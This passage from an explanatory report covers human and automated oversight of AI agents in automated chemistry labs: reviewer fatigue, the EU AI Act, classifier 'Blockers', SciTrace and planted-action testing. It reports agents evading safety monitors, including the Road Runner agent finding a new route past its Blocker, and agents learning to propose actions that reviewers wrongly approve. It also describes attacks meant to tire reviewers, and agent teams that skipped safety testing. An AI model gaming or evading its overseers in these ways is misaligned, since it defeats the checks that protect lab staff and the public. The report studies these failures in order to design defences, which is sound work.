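Nobody used the emergency stop or the ordinary stop control during the trial. The researcher could in principle have intervened at any time during those eight and a half hours, but only with controls that nobody had tried in a live campaign. Liu and colleagues also haven't tested a campaign in which a warning sign pauses the work until a person decides whether to continue.

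Later simulations with the stored data suggest that a chemist who approves more injections than the task needs may get a slower answer as well as more risk. With tight limits, the agent typically measured the best well at about its seventh injection. Twelve injections were enough for it to rank all six oxidants correctly every time. When allowed 28 injections, it worked through the plate in order and reached the best well only at the 21st, but this is weak evidence because only one simulation allowed that many.

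### How well people review

Much of the data on approval comes from coding agents, which often ask for permission. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users of the company's coding agent accepted 93 percent of its permission prompts. Anthropic's later *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97 percent.

A high approval rate doesn't prove that reviewers are careless. If 1 command in 100 is harmful, a perfect reviewer approves 99 percent. To find out how many harmful commands reviewers catch, someone has to show them commands known to be harmful.

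Anthropic tested whether human reviewers would refuse a dangerous command. It had 1,053 paid professional testers work on a coding task in a test environment. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt. Approving the command had no effect. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent when the command appeared early in a session and about 5 percent when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

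These results come from a company that was explaining why it had replaced most prompts with an automated check. The testers also weren't risking their own code, so they may have been less careful than someone at work. But low stakes don't easily explain the fall from 17 to 5 percent, because the stakes were equally low at the start.

People did much better at a different task in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). The participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email and travel. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a lounge pass or reading private messages. The 34 people who decided on every action blocked 59.6 percent of these overreaching actions and allowed 94 percent of the actions the task required. They spent an average of 142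 seconds on all 18 decisions, or about eight seconds each.

Several factors may explain the gap between 13.6 and 59.6 percent. Yan's prompts described each action in plain language, including the data, recipient or amount involved. The session was short, and more than a third of the requests were improper, which probably kept people alert. Some of the actions were also nearly harmless. Thirty of the 34 participants approved an unrequested call to the airport, but only seven approved a public post saying that the user was travelling.

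Another group of 35 people first set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them during the day. They then approved 67 percent of the improper actions they saw, compared with 40 percent in the group that decided everything. Their overall blocking rate was about 20 percentage points lower than that group's. Yan assigned some of these people to the rules group after the initial random assignment, so the comparison isn't fully randomized. Setting the rules may have made people feel protected, which could explain the difference.

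People who tire of approval prompts often switch them off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of file problems involving AI agents and found that user review was a factor in 105. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking, in some cases to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt didn't include enough information for the user to decide. In Anthropic's data, a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks turned off.

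In 1983, Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that the more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, and the less able the operator is to take over when the machine fails. She called this an "irony of automation". *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) connects it with later work on *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong, and concludes that supervising an agent wears down the abilities that supervision requires. Much of the paper's evidence on AI agents is recent and includes users' own reports, so the size of the long-term effect is uncertain.

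### Why asking more often can catch less

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) describes two hypothetical reviewers. One gets five requests and reads them carefully. The other gets hundreds and approves a malicious action near the end without reading it. The paper models fatigue without testing people, but Anthropic's figures allow a rough calculation.

Suppose a reviewer catches 17 percent of harmful actions among the first 50 requests of the day and 5 percent after that. If the reviewer sees all 400 actions and the harmful one is equally likely to be anywhere among them, the chance of catching it is about 6.5 percent. If the reviewer sees only the 40 that aren't routine, the chance is 17 percent, provided the harmful action is one of those 40. Reviewing only the non-routine actions therefore works better as long as the sorting sends more than about 38 percent of harmful actions to the reviewer.

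A review is also worth less when reviewers catch fewer harmful actions. In the earlier example of a possible $10 million fire, reviewers who caught 70 percent of harmful actions left an expected loss of $3,000. If they catch only 13.6 percent, a $50 review reduces the expected loss by just $1,360, to $8,640. The review still saves more than it costs, but most of the danger remains, so a laboratory can't justify a risky experiment merely by saying that someone approved it.

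A chemist who spends two hours on a new reaction should do much better than a tester clicking through a coding session. None of these studies measured how much better, so a laboratory should test its own reviewers. Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting known errors among the requests. The equipment must never be able to run a planted request. The laboratory also needs many planted requests, because a reviewer who catches 14 out of 20 has an observed rate of 70 percent, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 46 to 88 percent.

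### What the reviewer needs to see

Many approval prompts show a command instead of its effect. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* gives the example of a prompt to run a setup script, which looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains. Similarly, a chemist who sees only the name of a protocol file approves whatever steps the file contains.

Take the earlier example of a pump that adds a reagent to a litre of liquid over 30 minutes. A useful request might look like this:

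| Part of the request | Content |
|---|---|
| Exact action | pump 2 adds 50 millilitres of reagent to reactor 1 over 30 minutes, starting at six o'clock |
| Predicted effect | the liquid settles at 40°C, and the limit is 50°C |
| Worst plausible outcome | if the cooling fails and the pump keeps running, the liquid could boil |
| What nobody can undo | the reagent can't be removed once it is in the reactor |
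| What is new | the largest earlier batch was a quarter of a litre |
| Alternatives | half the speed, which keeps the liquid at 25°C but takes an hour, or another quarter-litre batch |
| Conditions | coolant at 15°C or below; the approval expires at half past six |

With this information, a reviewer can ask why the agent proposes to quadruple the batch or choose the slower version. In interviews and a survey for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners wanted similar information. They cared about whether an action matched their request, whether they could undo it, and whether they could work out afterwards what had happened.

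When reviewers can only approve or reject an action, approving it is the easy way to keep work moving, so other options matter. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes an Amazon agent service that offers two kinds of review. In one, the user confirms the action. In the other, the agent hands control back so the user can change the settings or add information before anything runs.

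The agent shouldn't write the whole request. The same report mentions work at Google DeepMind that anticipates attacks designed to tire reviewers out or show them harmless-looking summaries. A program should therefore fill in the exact action, the simulated temperature and the earlier batch sizes from the laboratory's own records. The agent can add its reasons in a separate place.

People tend to agree with an answer they have already seen, so even an accurate prediction can influence the reviewer too early. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that reviewers record their own view first. The chemist would write down the temperature they expect before the screen shows the predicted 40°C. If they wrote 70°C, one of the two estimates is badly wrong, and the pump should stay off until they know which. Reviewers run the same risk of being swayed when they approve limits that the agent has drafted,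 as in Toronto.

This takes time, and Mitchell and colleagues note that users may dislike systems that make them think harder. A laboratory can reserve it for actions that could hurt someone. Approval clicks are also poor training data for the agent. If developers reward an agent whenever a tired reviewer says yes, it may learn to write confident summaries that are easy to skim.

### Who should review

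The effect of human help depended heavily on expertise in a test of AutoLabs, a Pacific Northwest National Laboratory system that turns a chemist's description into instructions for a robot. In *AutoLabs*, Panapitiya, Saldanha and colleagues (2025) compared no human help, help from a non-expert and help from an expert on five experiments. Rock-Torcivia (2026) reports in *Inside AutoLabs* that the expert improved the results significantly, but that non-experts who answered the system's questions made the results less accurate than they were with no human help.

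The expert still missed some errors. The instructions left out commands to stir, put settings for vial caps on the wrong plate, and included an unintended delay that ruined a timed experiment. The models in this test, GPT-4o and o3-mini, are old, and newer ones probably make different mistakes. But a missing line is hard for any reviewer to notice, and a program that compares the protocol with a checklist is better suited to finding it.

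The person who approves an action should also not be the one who benefits from its result, as Mitchell and colleagues recommend. In a small laboratory, the only expert may be the scientist who wants the experiment. That scientist can reasonably approve actions that could only ruin a plate, while someone from another group or the safety office reviews those that could start a fire.

Reviewers also need to keep practising the work they review. A chemist who has spent two years approving an agent's syntheses may no longer notice when one smells or looks wrong. Mitchell and colleagues therefore suggest regular work without AI, along with breaks, rotation between tasks and monitoring of review times. This monitoring can reveal a tired reviewer, but it is also workplace surveillance, and reviewers who know they are being timed may wait before clicking instead of reviewing more carefully.

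### When two people are needed

Two reviewers who each catch 70 percent of harmful actions would together catch 91 percent if their mistakes were unrelated, but their mistakes are usually related. Suppose both trained in the same field and cannot recognise the same 20 percent of harmful actions, and each independently catches seven-eighths of the rest. Each still catches 70 percent alone, but together they catch only about 79 percent. A chemist and an electrical engineer will probably miss fewer of the same actions than two chemists would.

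In the fire example, a second reviewer with the same blind spots would cost $50 and remove about $875 of the remaining $3,000. For an action that can only ruin a $1,000 plate, the same review would be worth its cost only if the chance of harm were above about 57 percent, and the laboratory should refuse an action that risky.

It therefore makes sense to require two people to approve any action that could kill someone or release something that spreads, and any person's proposal to override a refusal or raise a safety limit. They should decide separately, because a second reviewer who sees the first signature is likely to trust it, and each may assume the other has checked the difficult part. If they disagree, the action should wait until they have resolved the cause of the disagreement. For experiments with dangerous organisms, a biosafety committee may also have to approve the work.

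### Silence as refusal

If nobody answers a request for approval, the action shouldn't run. The reviewer may be asleep, have lost the connection or not have understood the question, and none of these is a reason to go ahead. The Singapore report describes the same principle in agent platforms, which resume only after an explicit, recorded decision.

Some designs count inaction as approval. In an experiment on people supervising an agent that uses a computer, *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) treated letting the playback continue as approval and skipping as disagreement. This was reasonable for the experiment, but if a laboratory used the same rule, a supervisor who had left the room would approve every action.

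Anthropic's system stops its coding agent and asks a person after an automated check has blocked three of the agent's actions in a row, or 20 in a session. If the agent is running where it can't ask anyone, the process ends.

Ending a process when an approval request goes unanswered is safe for most software but sometimes dangerous in chemistry. If an agent asks halfway through a reaction whether it may keep cooling the vessel, the cooling must stay on even if no one answers. The laboratory should settle such questions before the reaction starts and approve the emergency response along with the experiment. Then, if a later request goes unanswered, nothing new begins and whatever is already running goes to a safe state.

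Waiting for approval also delays the work. If the agent submits a new reaction at eight in the evening and the chemist arrives at eight in the morning, the reactor stands idle for 12 hours. The agent can spend the night on measurements that are already approved. This is a better way to reduce the delay than a timer that automatically approves the reaction if nobody responds.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

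*Article 14* of the European Union's AI Act requires developers of "high-risk" AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its abilities and limits, notice anomalies, remain aware of automation bias, interpret and override its output, and stop it.

The article does not require a person to approve every action. It requires a set number of reviewers only when a system identifies people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces. Nobody may act on the result until two competent people have separately confirmed it, except in some policing and border uses.

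The AI Act may also place too much of the responsibility for automation bias on the companies that provide AI systems. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that this focus neglects design and context as causes of the bias. For example, a provider can warn users about over-reliance, but the laboratory decides whether one tired person gets 40 or 400 requests a day.

A system can be high-risk under the Act because it serves a purpose listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, education or law enforcement. It can also be high-risk because it is a product covered by the EU safety laws in Annex I, or a safety component of one, and the product needs an outside safety assessment. Annex III doesn't list choosing chemical experiments.

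The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, a 2026 amendment, narrowed the second route. An AI system is now a safety component only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. A system meant solely for automation or better performance doesn't qualify, so an agent that picks the next reaction probably wouldn't either. An AI system that shuts down a dangerous machine might qualify if the machine is a covered product.

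Article 2(6) of the Act also exempts AI systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. A university's own laboratory agent should normally qualify. A company that sells a similar agent for factory quality control can't rely on this exemption, because research is no longer the sole purpose.

As of December 2026, the high-risk requirements, including Article 14, don't yet apply to anyone. The Annex III rules were due to apply on 2 August 2026, but the amendment postponed them, partly because the technical standards were late. The timeline in European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, gives 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by Annex I. Even then, Article 14 probably won't cover most research laboratories, so it can't serve as their minimum standard. Other duties, such as those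 on workplace safety, apply whether or not the AI Act does.

### Fewer approvals or more

Le Cong, a Stanford professor who co-founded the laboratory-AI project LabOS, argues in the trade magazine GEN for fewer approvals. He compares laboratory agents to self-driving cars, saying people should choose the destination but don't always need to drive. Scientists would set the aims and constraints, govern the risks and interpret the results, while the AI handled routine execution. He would add one instruction: "Any actions not explicitly stated in the protocol need human approval."

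Users of Anthropic's coding agent rejected 39 percent of the plans it presented, compared with 3 percent of individual permission requests. This suggests that they read plans more critically than individual requests. It doesn't measure how well they spot danger, because users often reject a plan only because they prefer another approach.

The comparison with cars is weaker. Cars drive on familiar roads, and millions of journeys show how often they crash, whereas an open-ended agent is meant to enter unfamiliar situations and has no such record. Cong's instruction also needs a gate to enforce it, because an agent can lose or ignore a sentence in its prompt.

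Cong considers the risk of physical harm from a runaway AI fairly low because the AI would still need a human accomplice to, for example, make and release a virus. This is reassuring only while people carry out those steps. A self-driving laboratory is designed to automate such steps, so the argument weakens as automation succeeds.

The case for more approvals starts from the same unpredictability. Mitchell and colleagues argue that nobody can list all of an agent's possible actions and failures before it is in use, so people have to judge its actions while it runs. However, *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes how reviewers start approving actions out of habit, instead of examining them, when agents work faster than people can review. This "oversight saturation" can set in unnoticed long before anything fails.

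Each side is right about different actions. Sending reviewers fewer requests about routine work leaves them more attention for new reactions. Anthropic is moving most of its users away from approval prompts but still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to working systems themselves.

Yan's results suggest that campaign approvals should not be too broad. The participants' rules covered whole categories, such as spending money, so most people didn't want to commit to an answer in advance. The Toronto limits specified the wells, the method and the number of injections, which a chemist can judge. An approval to "run any oxidation below 80°C" would be much closer to Yan's categories, and an open-ended agent could find a dangerous reaction that fits it.

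## Automated reviewers and when they should ask a person

An automated reviewer is a program that judges a proposed action and allows it, blocks it or passes it to a person. It doesn't get tired, and it can check all 400 of the imaginary laboratory's daily actions, which leaves people more time for the few that need human review. But it also makes mistakes, so the laboratory has to decide which actions the reviewer may allow or block without asking a person.

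### A classifier that took over from a person

Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, tried this on reinforcement learners playing Atari games. A person watched every frame and saw what the agent was about to do. If the action would cause a catastrophe, the person replaced it with a safe one and the agent received a penalty. After about four and a half hours, the researchers used the person's decisions to train a classifier, the "Blocker", which then supervised the agent for another 12 to 24 hours at full speed.

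Losing at Atari does no real harm, so the researchers chose events in each game to count as catastrophes. In Pong, the agent's paddle must not go near the bottom of the screen. In Space Invaders, the agent must not shoot its own defensive barriers, and in Road Runner it must not lose a life on the first level. Without oversight, agents caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game.

The Blocker prevented every catastrophe in Pong and Space Invaders, and the agents still learned to play well. The Pong Blocker even worked on an agent trained to seek out the forbidden zone. But in Road Runner, which has more ways to die, the final Blocker reduced deaths from 50 to 1 per 10,000 frames.

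In Road Runner, a player who dies at the right moment repeats the first level, where points are easier to earn. An earlier Blocker stopped the usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames the agent found another. It ran along the very top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waited there for the Coyote to kill it. The Blocker presumably missed this because the position looked unlike the others, and deaths became almost as frequent as without oversight. The researchers then spent 20 minutes correcting labels in the training data and retrained the Blocker, which cut the death rate by a factor of 20.

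In one experiment, penalties alone did not make an agent safe. After mastering Pong, the agent still attempted a forbidden move about once every 80 games, apparently because it kept forgetting the penalty. A reviewer therefore has to stay in place even when the agent seems to have learned to avoid the move.

### Eight years of watching

Saunders and colleagues estimate the human labour as

$$C = t_{\text{human}} \times \rho \times N_{\text{cat}},$$

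where $t_{\text{human}}$ is the time a person needs for one observation, $\rho$ is the number of observations for each attempted catastrophe, and $N_{\text{cat}}$ is the number of catastrophe examples the classifier needs. In Pong, these were 0.8 seconds, 166 and 120, which gives a little over four hours. But the Pong agent soon learned to avoid most catastrophes, and $\rho$ rose to about 100,000. Had it been that careful from the start, collecting the same 120 examples would have taken 110 days. For Montezuma's Revenge, a game with many rooms and many ledges to fall from, they estimate at least a year.

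So the safer an agent is, the longer it takes to train its reviewer this way. If 1 in 10,000 of the imaginary laboratory's actions were dangerous, its staff would have to watch for more than eight years to see 120 of them.

Saunders and colleagues suggested that people could watch only when the agent came near danger or entered unfamiliar territory. Robotics researchers have since developed this idea. *UniIntervene++* (2026) describes an earlier system, ThriftyDAgger, that uses novelty and risk to decide when a person should step in. *UniIntervene++* trains a second agent alongside the robot's own to choose when to intervene, what correction to make and when to hand back control. A person can still take over as a last resort.

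Chemistry took a different route, because a language model already contains some information about hazards before it is given data on any local accident. *Risks of AI Scientists* (2024) describes several early systems. ChemCrow checked users' requests to keep the agent from following malicious ones and making hazardous chemicals. CLAIRify constrained the order of steps in a synthesis. SciGuard added a risk-control agent with long-term memory.

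### Four kinds of reviewer

Current reviewers use four main methods, often in combination:

| Reviewer | Input | Decision | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | the exact command and the recorded state of the equipment | block anything that breaks a rule | passes a hazard for which nobody wrote a rule |
| Trained classifier | measurable features of the action | give a risk score, and block or escalate above a threshold | gives a low score to a danger unlike its training examples |
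| Language model | the plan, its purpose and perhaps the earlier steps | allow, change, block or escalate, with reasons | accepts a plausible plan that has a physical flaw |
| Model of consequences | the command and the starting conditions | predict what will happen, and block if the prediction breaks a limit | omits a reaction or a fault that matters |

Suppose an agent proposes to run a familiar reaction in a vessel ten times as wide. Fixed rules would stop it only if one of them limited the volume. A classifier's training data might not include a vessel of that size. A language model would probably predict that a large vessel loses heat slowly, but might not work out how slowly. A good model of consequences would predict the temperature if someone had measured how much heat the reaction gives off.

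Delley and colleagues combine the first and last methods. Their simulated laboratory contains a table of incompatible chemicals and a mechanical model of the robot. Scientists can also inspect odd steps and write structured notes, which go into an archive for training. This lets a laboratory collect examples for a classifier without anyone watching every action.

Each of these reviewers should be able to stop an action on its own. A language model shouldn't be able to overrule a fixed rule, because an agent can give the model a persuasive argument for an exception. The rules still often have gaps, as LabGuard's misses showed, so a plan that breaks no rule may need a further check.

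### Do AI models recognise laboratory hazards?

LabSafety Bench tests this with 765 multiple-choice questions and 404 realistic laboratory scenarios, in which a model must identify hazards or predict the consequences of an unsafe action. None of the 19 models tested, including GPT-4o, identified hazards with more than 70 percent accuracy. These models are all at least a year old, and newer ones may well do better. *Safe-SDL* cites the benchmark as evidence that laboratories need safeguards that don't depend on a model's judgement.

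Written questions may also overstate the models' abilities. *LABSHIELD* warns of "paper safety", where a model can recite the rules but fails to apply them in a real, cluttered laboratory. It tested 33 models that can interpret images, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3. On average, they scored 32 percent lower in professional laboratory scenarios, where they had to notice things like transparent glassware, than on multiple-choice text questions. A reviewer that relies on cameras should therefore be tested with them.

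*ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) evaluated 22 models from families including Claude, GPT, Gemini, Llama, DeepSeek and Qwen. Nearly all did well on ordinary harmful content, such as hate speech, but much worse on safety in science. The science category mixes laboratory accidents with the release of dangerous knowledge, so its scores are only indirect evidence of how well a model recognises hazards. A comparison of two DeepSeek models is more useful for choosing a reviewer. DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, which is optimised for long reasoning, was less safe on several measures than the ordinary DeepSeek-V3.2, so better reasoning doesn't necessarily make a model a better reviewer.

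A more specialised option is El Agente Seguro, an AI agent for chemical safety that researchers presented in June 2026. In their Toronto trial, Liu and colleagues used checks that didn't judge whether an experiment was hazardous. They suggest that El Agente Seguro could assess the hazards before a researcher approves a campaign's limits. Assessing them at that stage is sensible because an error in the limits affects every later action. But the trial didn't include El Agente Seguro, so it doesn't show how many hazards the combination would catch. A laboratory should test the agent on plans with known hazards before relying on its approval.

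### Harm that takes several steps

A reviewer that looks at one action at a time can miss harm that comes from a combination. Swaminathan, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *SciTrace*, give an example from medicine. An agent has to design a dosing plan for a new drug that suppresses the immune system in transplant patients. It makes three requests:

1. It searches the literature on dosing.
2. It models the effects of doses between 50 and 500 milligrams.
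3. It writes a plan that raises the dose quickly to 500 milligrams, leaves no break for the drug to clear from the body, and checks patients once a month.

An older system, SafeScientist, approved all three because each was routine for the tool concerned. Together, they would have exposed vulnerable patients to a high dose that might have harmed them for weeks before anyone noticed. SciTrace changed the plan to a maximum of 200 milligrams, with weekly checks, breaks between doses and an ethics review before any increase.

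One of SciTrace's two additions to SafeScientist is a shared record of risks that follows a project through four stages: forming an idea, planning experiments, writing and final review. If the language model detects a danger in the original idea, the warning is still visible when the agent chooses its tools. Some pairs of warnings, such as one about misuse of biology and one about hazardous synthesis, raise the overall risk level further.

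The second is a check on each tool request in light of all the earlier ones. A language model answers three questions, and a formula turns the answers into a score:

$$s = 0.4\,h + 0.4\,c + r.$$

Here $h$ is 1 if the research request is harmful in itself, and $c$ is 1 if the sequence of steps is dangerous. Each is otherwise 0. The last term, $r$, is 0 if the individual tool request is safe, 0.1 if that is uncertain and 0.2 if it is unsafe. SciTrace blocks scores above 0.5, changes the plan for scores from 0.4 to 0.5, and allows anything lower. The dosing plan scored 0.5 because the sequence was dangerous and the safety of the last request was uncertain.

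Under this formula, an unsafe request that belongs to a harmless project and a harmless sequence scores only 0.2, so SciTrace allows it. That would be a bad rule for a reactor, where one unsafe command is enough to cause a fire.

Swaminathan and colleagues tested SciTrace on 240 high-risk research tasks and 120 tasks about risky tool use, covering six fields. The percentage of safe tool calls rose with all four models:

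| Model | No safety layer | SafeScientist | SciTrace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 38.5 | 76.3 | 91.2 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 40.2 | 78.1 | 92.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 42.0 | 79.5 | 93.8 |
| GPT-4o | 45.5 | 81.2 | 94.7 |

With Qwen2.5-72B, SafeScientist also approved every step of a dangerous sequence in 80 tasks. SciTrace caught 63 of these. It did worst in information science, where it caught 9 of 14. One sequence it missed scored zero, even though the agent looked up a list of employees, then their publications, then their pay bands, which together made a sensitive profile of each person.

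Most of the improvement in tool safety came from checking the sequence. With Qwen2.5-72B, adding only this check to SafeScientist raised the share of safe calls from 78.1 to 89.7 percent, while adding only the shared record of risks raised it to 79.2 percent.

Every task in the benchmark carries some risk, so we can't tell from the results how often SciTrace would interrupt harmless work. GPT-4o also decided which sequences counted as dangerous. In an informal comparison on 60 tasks, its scores matched human ratings fairly well in biology and chemistry (a correlation of about 0.81) but less well in physics and materials science (about 0.62).

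The dangerous sequences were also short, averaging 3.5 steps with a maximum of seven, while a laboratory campaign can have hundreds. SciTrace's record covers one run of a project, so an agent that bought an ingredient in one run and used it in another might escape notice. A laboratory could avoid this by attaching the history to each container and piece of equipment instead.

### Where to set the threshold

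The *escalation threshold* is the risk score above which a reviewer asks a person. Suppose a classifier scores the 4,000 actions that the imaginary laboratory proposes in ten days, and 40 of them are harmful. The results might look like this:

| Ask a person if the score is above | Harmful actions that run without a question | Harmless actions sent to a person | Questions per day | Harmful actions that run in the end |
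|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 20 | 8 | 3 | 26 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 90 | 12 | 19 |
| 0.2 | 4 | 364 | 40 | 15 |
| 0.05 | 1 | 1,561 | 160 | 26 |

Lowering the threshold reduces the classifier's false approvals from 20 to 1 but raises the number of questions from 3 to 160 a day. The last column adds the harmful actions that the person approves by mistake, assuming that one reviewer catches 70 percent of harmful actions in the first 50 questions of the day and about 21 percent after that. The lower rate is based on the proportional drop in Anthropic's test of coding-agent users. On these assumptions, the most cautious threshold is no better than the least cautious one, because the tired reviewer misses too many of the harmful actions that the classifier passes on.

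Swaminathan and colleagues measured a similar trade-off without a human reviewer. Using Qwen2.5-72B, they raised the threshold for blocking an action from 0.3 to 0.7. The share of safe tool calls fell from 94.1 to 88.8 percent, while the quality of the research rose slightly, from 3.63 to 3.78 on a five-point scale. Part of this difference can't come from the threshold, because the formula can't produce a score between 0.6 and 0.8. Blocking above 0.6 and blocking above 0.7 should therefore have the same effect, yet the reported safety rates differ by two percentage points. The cause might be random variation or a rounding error in the software. Either way, a difference of one or two percentage points is a poor reason to prefer one threshold to another.

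The right threshold also depends on how much damage an action could do. By the earlier rule for when a review is worth its cost, the threshold should be about 0.07 for an action that could ruin a $1,000 plate and 0.000007 for one that could start a $10 million fire. A laboratory can check whether about 7 in 100 actions with a score of 0.07 go wrong, but it can't realistically do the same for a score of 0.000007. A threshold is therefore reasonable for actions that could ruin a plate, but a person should review any action that could start a serious fire, whatever its score.

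Saunders and colleagues first set their threshold so low that the Blocker stopped many harmless moves, then raised it until the agent could learn the game. A laboratory can do the same with its low-stakes actions. It should check a random sample of the actions the reviewer approves, since otherwise it will find false alarms but miss most false approvals.

### Why the score fails on new kinds of action

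A risk score of 1 percent is accurate if about 1 in 100 actions with that score turns out to be harmful. A laboratory can check this against past cases for familiar actions. The classifier also produces a score for a new kind of reaction, but there are no past cases to check it against.

Suppose staff have trained a classifier on 10,000 reactions in water, using the temperature, pressure and volume of each. The agent then proposes its first reaction in a flammable solvent, at an ordinary temperature, pressure and volume. The classifier gives it a low score because the solvent isn't among its inputs. The Road Runner agent's move to the top corner was similar. A language model could take the solvent into account, but nobody would have checked its confidence on reactions of this kind either.

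An open-ended agent makes this worse because it keeps producing new kinds of action. If it also learns which proposals get through, it may increasingly propose actions that the reviewer wrongly approves, as the Road Runner agent did.

The reviewer should therefore check separately for novelty and ask a person whenever the laboratory's records show that an action is new, even if its score is close to zero. According to Saunders and colleagues, a program that decides when to ask must, for every new kind of catastrophe, either block the action or make sure a person is overseeing it. This standard is difficult to meet because someone has to define which situations are similar, which is also why asking a mentor is difficult in theory. But a laboratory has an advantage over a video game because it can usually hold a new experiment until a chemist has time to look at it.

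### When the reviewer is the same model

If an agent and its reviewer are the same language model, they will probably overlook many of the same hazards. Suppose the agent overlooks a serious hazard in 1 plan out of 100, and the reviewer misses 10 percent of hazards in general. If their mistakes were unrelated, 1 plan in 1,000 would pass review with an unnoticed hazard. If the reviewer instead misses 80 percent of the hazards that the agent overlooks, 8 in 1,000 would.

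SciTrace uses the same model as agent and reviewer to avoid a mismatch between them. In its GPT-4o test, GPT-4o also rated the results for safety, and that version received the highest rating of the four, 4.93 out of 5. GPT-4o may have done the best work, but the agent, reviewer and judge could all have missed a hazard that GPT-4o can't detect.

A reviewer's average score on a benchmark doesn't reveal this problem. A better test is to collect plans in which experts found hazards that the agent overlooked, and count how many of those hazards the reviewer catches. A model from another company may do better, though it has probably learned from many of the same textbooks and websites. A simulator or a fixed rule is more likely to catch different hazards, because it works from measurements and explicit limits.

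### Who is responsible for checking

More reviewers don't necessarily mean more checking. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single AI agents with teams of nine that used the same model. In one task, the agents had to write a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 percent of cases at an average cost of at most $1,000 per patient. The program couldn't meet both targets, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost.

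The teams' programs caught a smaller share of cases than a single agent's did. The average gap was 59 percentage points with Claude Mythos Preview, 36 with Claude Opus 4.7 and 35 with Opus 4.6, but only 5 with Opus 4.1 and about 1 with Sonnet 4.6. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five, at 3 points. A model's results on one task therefore don't predict how a team of its agents will behave on another.

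In the sepsis task, the main reason for the gap was that each agent kept to its own part of the work. Teams were less likely to test the finished program on real data, and when they noticed that the program was missing patients, they were less likely to fix it. Differences in testing, noticing and fixing accounted for 84 percent of the gap, although the evidence for this explanation was weaker in the news task.

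Srinivasan and colleagues then tried to make the teams safer. Having agents review each other's work didn't reliably help, even when they were told to look for safety problems in the whole system. Neither did telling every agent that it was personally responsible for safety. The most dependable remedy was to put one agent in charge of the whole program's safety, with authority to change any part of it, and to have the manager write down the safety requirements before dividing up the work. They tested only Claude models, and none of the tasks involved a laboratory.

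The same thing could easily happen in a laboratory where one agent chooses the reagents, another writes the heating programme and a third reserves the reactor. Each might do its job correctly while nobody checks whether that reactor can cool that reaction. One reviewer should therefore see the complete experiment and have the authority to stop it, and a named person should answer its questions. Unlike the safety lead in the software teams, this reviewer shouldn't change the experiment and run it without approval, because any changed version needs a new check.

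## Testing the limits and learning from failures

A laboratory with restrictions, automated reviewers and human approval still has to find out how many harmful actions get past them. The most direct way is to submit actions known to be harmful and count how many would have run. Staff should do this before the agent starts work and continue while it is in use.

### Planting harmful actions

Testers have to write down the correct outcome of each test beforehand, as they did for the Duke and Maryland filter. If a furnace has a limit of 120°C, the system should block a request for 121°C and allow one for 119°C. Testers should send both requests from every program that can reach the furnace, not only from the agent's tools.

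Some tests can use real equipment and harmless materials. For example, staff can fill a bottle with dyed water, record it as acid, and ask the robot to pour it into a container recorded as bleach. If the robot pours, the laboratory has found a false approval without mixing real acid and bleach. Other tests should cover missing sensor readings and harmful plans whose individual steps look harmless. Someone who did not write the limits should write most of the tests, because people who write limits tend to test the cases they already had in mind.

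Suppose 1 in 1,000 of the imaginary laboratory's actions is harmful. At 400 actions a day, that makes 146 harmful actions a year. If the gates stop all of 200 planted actions, the false approval rate could still be as high as 1.5 percent under the $3/n$ rule, which would let through about two harmful actions a year. Showing that fewer than one gets through every ten years would take about 4,400 tests without a miss. Programs can complete that many overnight, but a person who spent five minutes on each would need about 365 hours.

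Tests of human reviewers have to accumulate slowly because frequent tests make the job unrealistic. People who expect every third request to be improper stay more alert than people who see one a month. Planting one improper request a day among the 40 that a person reviews gives about 250 results in a working year, enough to measure a catch rate of 70 percent to within about 6 percentage points.

Staff also need to count false rejections. If the gates stop 2 percent of harmless actions, that is eight a day, compared with at most 0.4 harmful ones. About 19 out of 20 stops are then mistakes, and staff will soon get used to overriding them.

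### How much several layers help

Suppose that a bounds check catches 90 percent of harmful actions, an automated reviewer catches 80 percent and a person catches 70 percent. If every action must pass all three and their errors are independent, the share that gets through is $0.1\times0.2\times0.3=0.006$, or about 0.9 harmful actions a year. Other assumptions give quite different results:

| Arrangement | Harmful actions that run per year |
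|---|---|
| No checks | 146 |
| Bounds check only | 14.6 |
| Bounds check and automated reviewer | 2.9 |
| All three, independent errors | 0.9 |
| All three, but the person approves whatever the automated reviewer passed | 2.9 |
| All three, but the person sees only 40 actions a day, which include half of the harmful ones | 1.9 |
| All three, but the person reads all 400 and gets tired | 2.1 |
| All three, but no layer can recognise 1 percent of harmful actions | 2.3 |

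(The tired person catches 70 percent of harmful actions in the first 50 requests and 21 percent after that, as in the earlier example of a classifier's threshold.)

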